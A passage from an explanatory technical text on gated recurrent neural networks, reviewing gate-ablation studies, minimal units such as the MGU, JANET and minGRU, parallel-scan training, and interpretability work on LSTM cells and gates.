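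In Merrill's own experiments, the GRU and the ungated network both kept count, which the saturated theory rules out for them. Merrill trained two-unit networks to predict the next character in strings of the form aⁿbⁿc, with n between 5 and 1,000, and tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. Placing the c correctly requires keeping count. The LSTM, the GRU and the ungated network all reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

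This seems to contradict the failures that Weiss and colleagues reported. Merrill suspects that the training task made the difference, since predicting every character gives a network much more guidance than a single accept-or-reject label per string. The GRU must have been using intermediate values that the saturated analysis excludes. When Merrill added a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the memory at each step, accuracy fell to 53.9% for the GRU and 49.9% for the ungated network, but stayed at 99.9% for the LSTM.

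The theory describes the GRU well when noise blurs the finer differences between its states, but poorly without that noise. Even when its assumptions hold, this kind of proof establishes limits on what a state can store, but not what a network learns to store there. For example, Weiss and colleagues could prove from the equations that an LSTM cell can count, but to find out whether their trained network did so, they had to plot its ten cell values as it read 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's.

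## What is lost when gates are removed

A proof can show that a unit with fewer gates cannot count, but not how much that matters for speech or text. Researchers measure this with ablation, in which they remove a gate or a connection, train the reduced network from scratch and compare its score with the full network's.

Removing a gate from an LSTM usually means fixing it at 1. Without a forget gate, the cell keeps everything it has stored, as the 1997 version did. Without an input gate, it adds every candidate value in full, and without an output gate, it passes its whole squashed memory to the rest of the network at every step.

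### Removing one LSTM gate at a time

In 2014, Chung and colleagues compared LSTM, GRU and ungated networks on music and raw speech signals. The gated networks outperformed the ungated one most clearly on speech, but neither the LSTM nor the GRU was consistently better than the other. They did not remove gates one by one, so their results can't show which gate made the difference.

Greff and colleagues tested the parts of a standard LSTM separately by making one change at a time. They trained the standard LSTM and the eight resulting variants on three tasks: labelling each short slice of a recording with one of 61 speech sounds, turning pen movements into characters, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. Each network had 200 runs per task with randomly chosen training settings, for 5,400 runs in all. The table compares the best 20 runs of each variant with the best 20 of the standard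 LSTM.

| Change to the LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| No output gate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| No tanh on the candidate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| No tanh on the cell's output | worse | worse | worse |
| Input gate tied to 1 − f | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
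| No peepholes | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
| Extra connections between gates | no significant change | no significant change | worse |

Tying the input gate to the forget gate stops a cell from counting, but it didn't measurably hurt performance in Greff and colleagues' experiments, so the tasks they tested probably don't require counting. They suspect that the tanh on the cell's output matters because it keeps very large cell values from reaching the rest of the network. A GRU doesn't need this tanh because its state is already bounded.

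Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, removed each of the three gates in turn and tested the network on different tasks. In one, the network read two numbers with distracting characters mixed in and output their sum or difference. In another, it predicted the next character of artificial XML, in which randomly named tags open and close. In a third, it predicted the next word of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Scores on this third task are perplexities, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better.

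| Network | Arithmetic | XML | Next word (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| No forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| No input gate | 75.1% | 41.4% | 85.1 |
| No output gate | 86.7% | 42.1% | 82.3 |
| Full LSTM, forget bias starting at 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| Ungated network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |

The XML scores are low for every network because no network can predict the letters of a random tag name. The word-prediction column gives results for networks with 20 million parameters, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting.

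Removing the forget gate gave the worst language-modelling perplexity in Jozefowicz and colleagues' table, worse even than a network with no gates. In smaller networks, with 5 million parameters and no dropout, perplexity rose less, from about 110 to 120. These figures don't support the paper's description of the forget gate as relatively unimportant for this task.

However, the LSTM did slightly better without a forget gate on Piano-midi, one of the two music collections tested, so the gate is not essential everywhere. Greff and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the forget gate made their LSTM worse on the Bach chorales.

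The comparison between the LSTM and the GRU also depended on the initial forget bias. With a bias of 0, an LSTM begins training with a retention factor of about 0.5, so it loses about half its memory at every step. Starting the bias at 1 let the LSTM overtake the GRU on arithmetic and narrowed the gap on XML. Jozefowicz and colleagues warn that someone who neglects this setting could wrongly conclude that LSTMs cannot learn long-range dependencies.

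### Why the studies disagree about the output gate

Greff and colleagues found the output gate important for speech and handwriting, but Jozefowicz and colleagues called it the least important of the three gates. Most of this disagreement seems to come from the choice of data. Jozefowicz and colleagues did not test speech or handwriting. Both groups tested music, and neither found that removing the gate did much harm there. On the Nottingham collection of tunes, removing it slightly lowered the LSTM's error, from 3.49 to 3.41.

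Greff and colleagues also guessed that language modelling would behave like music. Removing the output gate raised perplexity by only 0.9 in word prediction, which fits that guess.

Neither group tested why continuous signals should need the output gate more. One possible reason is that a speech sound lasts for many slices of a recording, while each character or word in text arrives complete. A cell processing speech would therefore have to accumulate information for a while before its contents are useful, and an output gate could keep those contents out of the output until then.

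The two groups also used different LSTMs. Greff and colleagues' version had peepholes, so its gates still received the cell state when the output gate was closed. Jozefowicz and colleagues' version had no peepholes, so closing the output gate also kept the cell state from reaching the gates. The equations that Jozefowicz and colleagues printed give the output gate a tanh instead of a sigmoid, which would let it range from −1 to 1. If that is not a misprint, the two groups removed different kinds of output gate.

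### Why ablation cannot show what a gate encodes

Ablation measures how much a score depends on having a gate available during training, without examining the gate's values. The large drop on arithmetic shows that the LSTM needs some way to discard old content, but not which characters trigger this or what it discards. Two LSTMs could use their forget gates for different purposes and still show the same drop in score when the gates are removed.

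A small drop in performance is just as hard to interpret, because the reduced network is trained from scratch and can learn a different solution. The small drop on word prediction shows that an LSTM can do the task nearly as well without an output gate, but not that the output gates in a normally trained LSTM do nothing. Testing that would require changing the gates in the trained network.

Test scores also depend on the training settings, often more than on the gates. Greff and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test scores on every task. They tuned the settings separately for each variant. Many studies of smaller units did not, so small differences in their results are hard to trust.

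### One gate against two

Zhou and colleagues compared their one-gate MGU only with the GRU, giving both the same number of hidden units in each comparison. They report no repeat runs.

| Task | GRU | MGU | GRU parameters | MGU parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two marked numbers (squared error) | 0.0041 | 0.0045 | 62,000 | 41,400 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 61.8% | 62.6% | 30,600 | 20,400 |
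| Handwritten digits, one row at a time | 87.53% | 88.07% | 38,700 | 25,800 |
| Next word, 500 units (perplexity) | 101.64 | 105.89 | 1,053,000 | 702,000 |

The MGU's two wins are narrow, and both units did badly on those tasks. Guessing would classify about 50% of the film reviews correctly. Zhou and colleagues also used the reviews in bag-of-words form, which records the words that occur but not their order, so the task was a poor test of memory for sequences. On the digits, the MGU classified only 54 more of the 10,000 test images correctly.

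A later study suggests that the digit scores mainly reflect how Zhou and colleagues trained the networks. In *Simplified Minimal Gated Unit Variations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Heck and Salem (2017) trained a plain MGU on the same row-by-row task and reached 97.6% accuracy with half as many units and 50 passes through the training data, compared with 16,000 in the earlier study. They also used a different training algorithm and a learning rate of 0.001 rather than 0.00000001. When they lowered their rate to 0.00001, accuracy after 50 passes fell to 69.5%. Because training settings can change accuracy this much, a lead of half a percentage point in a single run is very weak evidence that one type of unit is better than another.

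The MGU did train faster. A pass through the word-prediction data took 198 seconds against the GRU's 211, and the digits fed in one row at a time took 158 seconds against 182. The MGU was about three times as fast on the film reviews (5.0 seconds against 14.1) and on digits fed in one pixel at a time (48.1 seconds against 145.3). Removing a third of the multiplications should make a unit at most one and a half times as fast, so something else, perhaps the software, must have contributed to the larger gains.

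The GRU was so slow on the pixel task that Zhou and colleagues stopped it early. There is therefore no final GRU score to compare with the MGU's 84.25%, although the MGU was scoring higher than the GRU after 710 passes.

### Equal units, equal parameters and equal time

The GRU clearly did better only on word prediction. With 500 units in each model, however, the GRU has 351,000 more parameters, so its size alone might explain the better result.

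Researchers can compare an MGU network with a GRU network that has either the same number of units or the same number of parameters. With equal units, both networks carry forward the same number of stored values, so the comparison shows what the GRU's second gate adds to a memory of that size. With equal parameters, the MGU network has more units and therefore a larger memory, so the comparison shows whether the parameters improve performance more in a second gate or in extra units.

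Zhou and colleagues trained both units at seven sizes, which makes it possible to compare them in several ways.

| What is held equal | GRU perplexity | MGU perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 101.64 (500 units) | 105.89 (500 units) |
| Parameters, about 0.7 million | 102.33 (400 units, 722,400) | 105.89 (500 units, 702,000) |
| Time per pass, about 198 seconds | 102.55 (300 units) | 105.89 (500 units) |

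When the parameter counts are matched, the gap shrinks from 4.25 to 3.56, so the GRU's size explains only a small part of its lead. The best MGU of any size scored 105.89. A GRU with 200 units and 241,200 parameters scored about the same, 105.75, with roughly a third of the parameters. On the validation data, a separate set used for checking progress, the 500-unit MGU was slightly ahead of that small GRU (110.68 against 111.28) but behind every GRU with 300 to 500 units.

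These counts also cover only the gates and candidates. The whole MGU network with 400 units had 4.8 million parameters, of which 481,600 were in the gates and candidates. Most of the rest connect the units to the 10,000-word vocabulary. At that size, choosing the MGU over the GRU therefore saves a third of the gate and candidate parameters but only about 5% of the full network's.

### Cutting down the last gate

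Heck and Salem went further and removed parts of the MGU's single gate. MGU1 drops the input from the gate, MGU2 drops the input and the bias, and MGU3 keeps only the bias. The results below are for a learning rate of 0.001.

| Unit | What the gate depends on | Digits, 28 rows | Digits, 784 pixels | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGU | state, input, bias | 97.6% | 96.8% | 46% |
| MGU1 | state, bias | 98.1% | 92.8% | 49.2% |
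| MGU2 | state | 98.2% | 97.1% | 56.2% |
| MGU3 | bias | 96.6% | 29% | 39.7% |

An MGU3 gate has the same value at every step, so each unit forgets at a fixed rate regardless of the input. This worked almost well enough on sequences of 28 rows, but MGU3 failed on sequences of 784 pixels. Heck and Salem caution that MGU3 might need different settings or longer training.

MGU2's strong results are more surprising, because the gate that controls how much of the new candidate is written does not receive the current input. The input still affects the candidate, and it affects the gate one step later through the stored state.

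Heck and Salem recommend MGU2 as a possible replacement for the MGU and the GRU, but the evidence for that is thin. MGU1 can do everything MGU2 can, because setting its bias to 0 turns it into MGU2, so its 4.3-point lower score on the pixel task must come from training. Heck and Salem report only one result for each setting, and they note large spikes in accuracy from one pass to the next. In the news task, each word entered the network as a single number, its frequency rank, which may explain why all four units did poorly.

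Comparisons between the standard LSTM and versions with slimmed-down gates give a similarly unclear ranking. In *Performance of Three Slim Variants of The Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Layer* (2019), the standard LSTM had the best average accuracy across several learning rates and activation functions, and two of the slimmed versions were only slightly worse. One of those two had the best single result, but its lead was less than one percentage point, which is too small to be meaningful given how much the scores varied.

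### An LSTM with only a forget gate

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, asked whether anyone would have added the other two gates if the LSTM had started with a forget gate alone. Their unit, JANET (for "just another network"), removes the input and output gates and the tanh on the cell's output. The cell state and the hidden state then become the same vector:

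```
fₜ = σ(W_f [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)
hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ tanh(W_h [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_h)
```

This is a GRU whose reset gate stays at 1. With g in place of 1 − f, it is also the equation that Tallec and Ollivier derived from an argument about stretched time. It has as many parameters as an MGU, but its candidate always uses the full old state.

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby let the unit write more than it forgets by subtracting 1 from the gate's input before calculating the share to write. A unit that keeps 90% of its memory then writes about 23% of its candidate instead of 10%, so its state can grow beyond 1.

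Each network had 128 units per layer and was trained ten times. The tasks were to recognise digits from images read one pixel at a time, to do the same with the pixels in a fixed scrambled order, and to classify heartbeats from recordings of 216 steps. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation.

| Network | Digits | Scrambled digits | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| JANET | 99.0% ± 0.1 | 92.5% ± 0.8 | 89.4% ± 0.2 |
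| LSTM | 98.5% ± 0.2 | 91.0% ± 0.5 | 87.4% ± 0.1 |
| Ungated network | 10.8% ± 0.7 | 67.8% ± 20.2 | 73.5% ± 4.5 |

This is better evidence than the MGU comparisons because the runs were repeated, and the gap on heartbeats is many times the variation between runs. But both networks used the same learning rate and the same method of setting the starting biases, a method Tallec and Ollivier proposed for long memories. JANET needs this method because a unit with the usual forget bias of 1 keeps only about 4% of a stored value after ten blank pixels, whereas one set for the longest range keeps at least 97% after twenty.

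On the ordinary digits, the special biases kept the LSTM's training from occasionally failing completely but lowered the best accuracy it reached, so its score in the first column is not its best. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby accept that better starting values might restore the LSTM's lead, and they expect it to perform best at next-word prediction.

They also suggest why fewer gates might help. When a JANET unit's forget gate is near 1, the gradient passes from one state to the next almost unchanged. In an LSTM, the error also passes through the output gate and its tanh, which makes training less smooth. If this is right, the extra gates make the LSTM more flexible but also harder to train.

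### Keeping the gates and removing the rest

An LSTM contains an ungated network, since its candidate, tanh(W_c [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_c), is the ungated update from the beginning of the first section. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) asked how much this network contributes once the gates are in place.

Writing out the cell update over many steps shows why it might contribute little. The cell state is a weighted sum of all the candidates so far. The weight of the candidate from step j is

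```
wⱼ = iⱼ ⊙ fⱼ₊₁ ⊙ fⱼ₊₂ ⊙ … ⊙ fₜ
```

or the share written at step j times every retention factor since. If each candidate depends only on the input at its own step, everything the cell knows about context comes from these weights.

Levy and colleagues replaced the candidate with a linear function of the current input, then also removed the output gate. In another test, they instead removed the previous state from all the gates. They used existing systems whose settings had been tuned for the LSTM, and trained the full LSTM five times to see how much its score varied. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and the parsing score is the percentage of words linked to the correct governing word.

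| Network | Next word, medium (perplexity) | Next word, large (perplexity) | Translation (BLEU) | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 38.19 | 90.60 |
| Candidate ignores previous state | 80.5 | 76.0 | 37.84 | 90.77 |
| Same, without output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 38.36 | 90.70 |
| Candidate and gates ignore previous state | 83.3 | 82.9 | 36.98 | 90.53 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 26.52 | 87.75 |

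Removing the gates did by far the most damage. Making the candidate ignore the previous state did little harm and improved word prediction. The settings favoured the full LSTM, so these results are good evidence that the LSTM didn't need a candidate that depends on the previous state for these tasks. The losses in the fourth row are harder to interpret, since better settings might have reduced them.

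The model in that row matters for later designs because its only recurrence is the direct path from one cell state to the next. It matched the LSTM in parsing and in the medium-sized word-prediction model, but did worse in the large one and in translation. It lost about one point on two question-answering systems.

Jozefowicz and colleagues had already found part of this idea in 2015, when they ran an automated search through about 10,000 recurrent designs. One of the best three was a GRU-like unit whose update gate ignored the previous state. It scored higher than the GRU on arithmetic (92.1% against 89.6%) and XML (47.5% against 46.0%), but did worse at word prediction with 20 million parameters (94.6 against 91.7, where lower is better).

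### From the GRU to the minGRU

In *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) removed the previous state for a different reason. They wanted a gated network that could process all positions at once during training, as transformers do. A GRU has to finish one step before it can start the next, which makes training on long sequences slow.

They derive the minGRU in two steps.

1. Remove hₜ₋₁ from the update gate and the candidate. The reset gate only controlled how much of hₜ₋₁ entered the candidate, so it has nothing left to do and disappears.
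2. Remove the tanh from the candidate. It helped to keep training stable when the state fed back into the gates, and that feedback is now gone.

```
zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + b_z)
h̃ₜ = W_h xₜ + b_h
hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ
```

The new state still lies between the old state and the candidate. But without the tanh, the candidate can have any size, so the state is no longer confined to the range from −1 to 1.

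The minLSTM takes three steps.

1. Remove hₜ₋₁ from the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate.
2. Remove both tanh functions.
3. Remove the output gate. The hidden state then equals the cell state, so one of the two vectors is redundant.

```
fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + b_f)
iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + b_i)
h̃ₜ = W_h xₜ + b_h
hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ
```

Feng and colleagues also give a version that divides both gates by their sum, so they add up to 1. With f = 0.9 and i = 0.2, the unit keeps 82% of its old state and adds 18% of the new candidate. This stops the state from growing with the length of the sequence, but it also prevents the unit from counting the way an LSTM does.

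When the input and the state have the same size, a minGRU has about 33% of a GRU's parameters, and a minLSTM has about 38% of an LSTM's.

### Why ignoring the previous state permits parallel training

For a single unit, both new updates have the form

```
hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ
```

In a minGRU, aₜ is 1 − zₜ and bₜ is zₜ times the candidate, and both depend only on the input at step t. The whole sequence is known during training, so a computer can calculate every aₜ and bₜ at the same time. In an ordinary GRU, aₜ also depends on hₜ₋₁, so the computer must first calculate hₜ₋₁ and all the states before it.

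The states themselves still depend on one another, but steps of this form can be combined before anyone knows the starting state. Two steps in a row give

```
h₂ = a₂ (a₁ h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂ a₁) h₀ + (a₂ b₁ + b₂)
```

which is again a number times the old state plus another number. If the first step is h₁ = 0.9h₀ + 0.2 and the second is h₂ = 0.5h₁ + 0.1, the pair is equivalent to the single step h₂ = 0.45h₀ + 0.2. A computer can combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then join the results, and so on. Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so 12 rounds are enough for 4,096 steps. This method is called a parallel scan.

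This method would not work if the state passed through a tanh at every step, because two consecutive steps of that kind do not simplify to one step of the same kind. It also would not work with the GRU's gates or the MGU's single gate, because these also read the previous state.

On sequences of 512 steps, Feng and colleagues found that a training step ran 175 times as fast with the minGRU as with the GRU, and 235 times as fast with the minLSTM as with the LSTM. On sequences of 4,096 steps, the minGRU was 1,324 times as fast and the minLSTM 1,361 times. They wrote all four networks in plain PyTorch to make the comparison fair. PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU are heavily optimised, so the gain over those would be smaller. The new units also needed about 88% more memory during training.

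### What the faster units give up

A minGRU gate in the first layer depends only on the current item. For example, it can learn to store every name, but it can't learn to store a name only when a certain word came earlier. A second layer can do this to some extent because its input is the first layer's state, which contains information about earlier items.

Feng and colleagues tested how extra layers affect selective copying, a task in which the network must remember the relevant symbols in a sequence and ignore the others.

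| Layers | minLSTM | minGRU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% ± 2.0 | 37.0% ± 2.3 |
| 2 | 85.7% ± 5.8 | 96.8% ± 3.2 |
| 3 | 96.0% ± 2.8 | 99.5% ± 0.2 |

*Were RNNs All We Needed?* attributes the minLSTM's larger variation to its separate forget and input gates. Training can push the two gates in different directions, which makes the balance between old and new content harder to control, whereas the minGRU sets that balance with a single gate.

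The new units also performed about as well as more recent designs. In predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works, the minGRU reached a test loss of 1.548 and the minLSTM 1.555, compared with 1.547 for a transformer and 1.575 for Mamba, a recurrent model from 2023 that can also train in parallel. On nine sets of recorded data for controlling simulated robots, the minGRU had an average score of 78.2 and the minLSTM 78.1, compared with 78.8 for a version of Mamba and 76.4 for a transformer.

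Those comparisons show that the minimal units are competitive, but not how much performance they lost, because Feng and colleagues did not compare the units' accuracy with that of a full GRU or LSTM on the same tasks. The closest controlled comparison is the fourth row of the table from Levy and colleagues, where the loss ranged from almost nothing in parsing to four points of perplexity in the large word-prediction model.

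Adding layers does not restore everything a simplified unit loses, because no number of layers lets it solve the parity task. The unit can therefore do well on the Shakespeare and selective copying tasks and still lack an ability that the full GRU has. An ablation reveals such a loss only if one of its tasks requires that ability.

The xLSTM, a 2024 extension of the LSTM from a group that includes Hochreiter, has two building blocks, one for each kind of recurrence. The mLSTM drops the dependence on the previous hidden state so that it can train in parallel, and it stores its memory in a matrix instead of a vector. The sLSTM keeps the dependence and has to run one step at a time. According to Feng and colleagues, the xLSTM's developers found that a version with only mLSTM blocks performed about as well as versions that included sLSTM blocks, and sometimes better.

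The xLSTM also changes what a gate value means. It replaces some sigmoids with exponentials, which have no upper limit, and adds a normaliser state to keep the results in scale. A sigmoid gate of 0.2 always means the unit writes 20% of its candidate, but the effect of an exponential gate of 3 on the output also depends on the normaliser, which in turn depends on the gate values at earlier steps.

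## Watching cells and gates while the network runs

Researchers can study what a trained network stores by recording its cell states and gates while it runs and looking for patterns in the recordings. This is more direct than an ablation study, which compares test scores. The best-known examples of readable memory in LSTMs come from studies of these recordings, most of them published between 2015 and 2018.

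### Cells that follow quotes and line breaks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) studied networks that predict the next character of a text. The texts were Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters), which is almost entirely plain English, and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million), which is full of brackets, comments and indentation. LSTMs and GRUs did about equally well, and both clearly beat the ungated networks.

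"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" examines a cell by printing a passage and colouring each character by the value of tanh(c) at that point, from red for −1 to blue for +1. The colour comes from the cell state, so it shows what the cell stores even while the output gate is closed.

In some cells, the colours matched a feature of the text. One cell started each line with a high value that fell slightly with every character until the next line break, so it worked as a line-length counter. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the brackets that follow an "if" in the code. Another became more active as the code's indentation deepened.

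The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training carried gradients back through only 100. An error at the end of such a quotation therefore couldn't directly correct what the network did at its start. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first learned from shorter quotations and then generalised. Consistent with this, the LSTM's predictions early in training resembled those of a model that uses only the previous character, and later those of models that use the previous two, three and four characters.

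To keep half of its value over 230 characters by retention alone, a cell needs a typical forget gate of about 0.997.

A cell's value can follow a pattern in the text without affecting the predictions. Karpathy and colleagues therefore compared the LSTM with a statistical model that uses only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM was only slightly better at predicting closing curly brackets in the Linux code when the opening bracket was less than 20 characters back. Its advantage grew as that distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The LSTM was also much better at predicting the line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters.

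The LSTM as a whole therefore uses information from more than 20 characters back. The line-length cell is an obvious possible source of the line-break predictions, but the comparison can't confirm this because other cells may carry the same information.

### How often gates are open or closed

Karpathy and colleagues also counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9 as the network processed the test text. They plotted each gate as a point, with the share of time below 0.1 on one axis and the share above 0.9 on the other. A gate that is usually between these values appears near the origin.

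Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept most of their contents at every step. No forget gate was always below 0.1, which means no cell relied only on the current step's input. No output gate was always open or always closed.

Most gates in the first layer were rarely near 0 or 1, unlike those in the two layers above it. Karpathy and colleagues wrote that they struggled to explain this pattern, which appeared in all their models. It limits how long the first layer can hold information, because a forget gate that stays below 0.9 gives a stored value a half-life of less than seven steps.

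They found a similar pattern in a GRU, where the first layer's reset gates were almost never above 0.9 and its update gates were rarely below 0.1. They took this as a sign that the layer barely uses its previous state. The counts don't establish this, because in their equations a GRU unit ignores its past only when the update gate is near 1 and the reset gate is near 0. Gates of 0.5 would produce the same counts while keeping half of the old state at each step.

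The first-layer pattern also appears in a network for radio signals. In *Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Distributed Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors*, Rajendran, Meert and colleagues (2017) trained a two-layer LSTM with 128 cells per layer to identify 11 ways of encoding data in a radio wave. The first layer's gates were rarely near 0 or 1, and many of its cells followed the rises and falls of the incoming signal. The second layer held values for longer. The plots cover only one signal of 128 time steps, so they show much less than Karpathy and colleagues' counts over a whole test set.

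Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, made the same plots for a GRU with one layer of 15 units. The network read expressions such as "(ten minus (five plus three))" one symbol at a time and had to give the result. Some of its update gates were saturated for much of the time, and a few spent more time near 1 as the expressions got longer. Hupkes and colleagues use the original GRU convention, so a gate near 1 means the unit is keeping its memory, whereas the same position in Karpathy and colleagues' plots means the unit is overwriting it.

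The first layer may be diffuse because it can process mainly recent input when a higher layer holds the longer memory. The saturated gates in the one-layer GRU fit this idea, but that network also differed in size and task, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Saturation counts also discard the order of events. A quote cell may need to clear its memory only once in several hundred characters, so on the plot its forget gate would look almost the same as one that never closes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms* by plotting saturation at each step, averaged over 500 sequences, for LSTMs attached to an external memory. When the task was to repeat a sequence in reverse, gate saturation changed sharply after the symbol marking the end of the input. In the arithmetic task, it peaked at the plus and minus signs, which separate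 terms.

### The sentiment neuron

The most famous readable cell comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They spent about a month training an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character), without labels for which reviews were positive.

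They then ran labelled reviews through the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its final cell states. The fitting method pushed the weights of unhelpful units towards zero, and one unit stood out. On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, this unit's final values formed two distinct groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on its value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

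Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that one unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment. OpenAI also wrote in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that the unit contained "almost all of the sentiment signal".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because other units could hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2025), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this on Radford and colleagues' trained network by changing which units the classifier could use. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on four sets of reviews.

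| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The classifier did almost as well without the sentiment neuron as with it, and slightly better on the Stanford dataset. The neuron alone came closest to the full set of units on IMDB, the dataset Radford and colleagues had used for their comparison, and was about three points behind on the three datasets of shorter reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the sentiment neuron alone.

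A single unit is a very good indicator of sentiment, but many other units also carry information about it. Donnelly and Roegiest's test gives less evidence about whether the network needs that unit, because they removed it only from the classifier's input. The unit was still active while the network processed the reviews, and the other units may have received some of their information from it.

Radford and colleagues had also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. With the value at 1, the network wrote mostly favourable reviews, and with it at −1, mostly complaints. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The change in tone is evidence that the unit affects what the network writes, but Radford and colleagues showed only a handful of samples and did not measure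 the size of the effect.

Radford and colleagues describe the "sentiment neuron" as tracking local sentiment, although its name suggests an opinion of the whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest found that the network's full final state depends heavily on the last few words. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. One extra word made little difference to accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to 50.30%, about the same as guessing.

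### Searching for groups of cells

Colouring a passage by one cell at a time is slow and misses patterns that involve several cells. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool that starts from the text instead.

1. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, such as 0.3.
2. The tool finds every cell whose value stays above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require the cells to be below it just before or just after.
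3. The tool searches a large body of text for other passages in which many of the same cells are above the threshold and lists the 50 best matches.
4. The user compares the matches with one another and with labels such as parts of speech.

The first test used an artificial language with brackets nested up to four levels deep. Selecting the start of a fourth-level section revealed several cells that were active at that depth. The matching passages were other fourth-level sections of various lengths.

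They then studied a two-layer LSTM that predicted the next word of English news text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches were other noun phrases, many starting with different words. Selecting a passage that began with "has invited" mostly returned verb phrases. Nobody had trained the network to recognise noun or verb phrases.

The search is less selective than a gallery of chosen cells, because the user doesn't pick the matches and some may contradict the user's guess. But noun phrases are common in news text, so a list of them is weaker evidence than it looks. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis, so they separately analysed all labelled multi-word phrases. The patterns of active cells separated noun phrases from verb phrases.

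Because the tool selects only cells with values above the threshold, it would miss a cell that marks a phrase by dropping towards −1.

Strobelt and colleagues also found that single cells were rarely readable in text and biological data, apart from a few cells for quotes, brackets and commas. Readable cells were more common in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some switched on at the start of a familiar chord progression and off when it ended. The team attributes the difference to the music's more regular long-term structure.

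### Gates at the boundaries between speech sounds

Studies of speech have looked at gates more than at cells. In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) trained an LSTM with 256 units to turn a description of a text into the acoustic features of a voice. The average value of its 256 forget gates peaked at the boundaries between phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

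A higher forget gate value means that a cell keeps more of its contents. On average, the cells therefore kept the most at the phoneme boundaries, where the gate peaked, and gradually less within each sound. Wu and King note that the match with the boundaries is unsurprising, since the network's input already indicated where they were.

Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed that problem by training networks to reproduce sound without giving them any information about phonemes. They averaged each type of gate over its 32 units and marked a boundary wherever the average rose sharply from one moment to the next. The score below has a maximum of 100 and penalises marking too many boundaries.

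| Source of the predicted boundaries | Score |
|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.54 |
| Grouping similar stretches of sound, no neural network | 81.61 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.15 |
| GRU reset gate | 78.94 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.75 |
| One boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |
| LSTM output gate | 61.97 |

The forget and update gates respond to something that happens at phoneme boundaries, but the LSTM's output gate was no better at locating them than regular spacing would be. The method without a neural network scored almost as high as the best gate, so the gates may be reacting to any sudden change in the sound, which often happens at a boundary, rather than to phonemes. The scores are also somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues tried different thresholds for marking a boundary and reported the best results.

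They observed that the GRU's gates rose and fell much like the LSTM's forget gate. Their printed equations follow the later GRU convention, under which this would mean that the two networks did opposite things with their memory. If their software used the original convention, the networks did the same thing. The boundary scores are valid either way, but they don't show whether the GRU was holding or replacing its memory at the boundaries.

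### A high forget gate can accompany a changing memory

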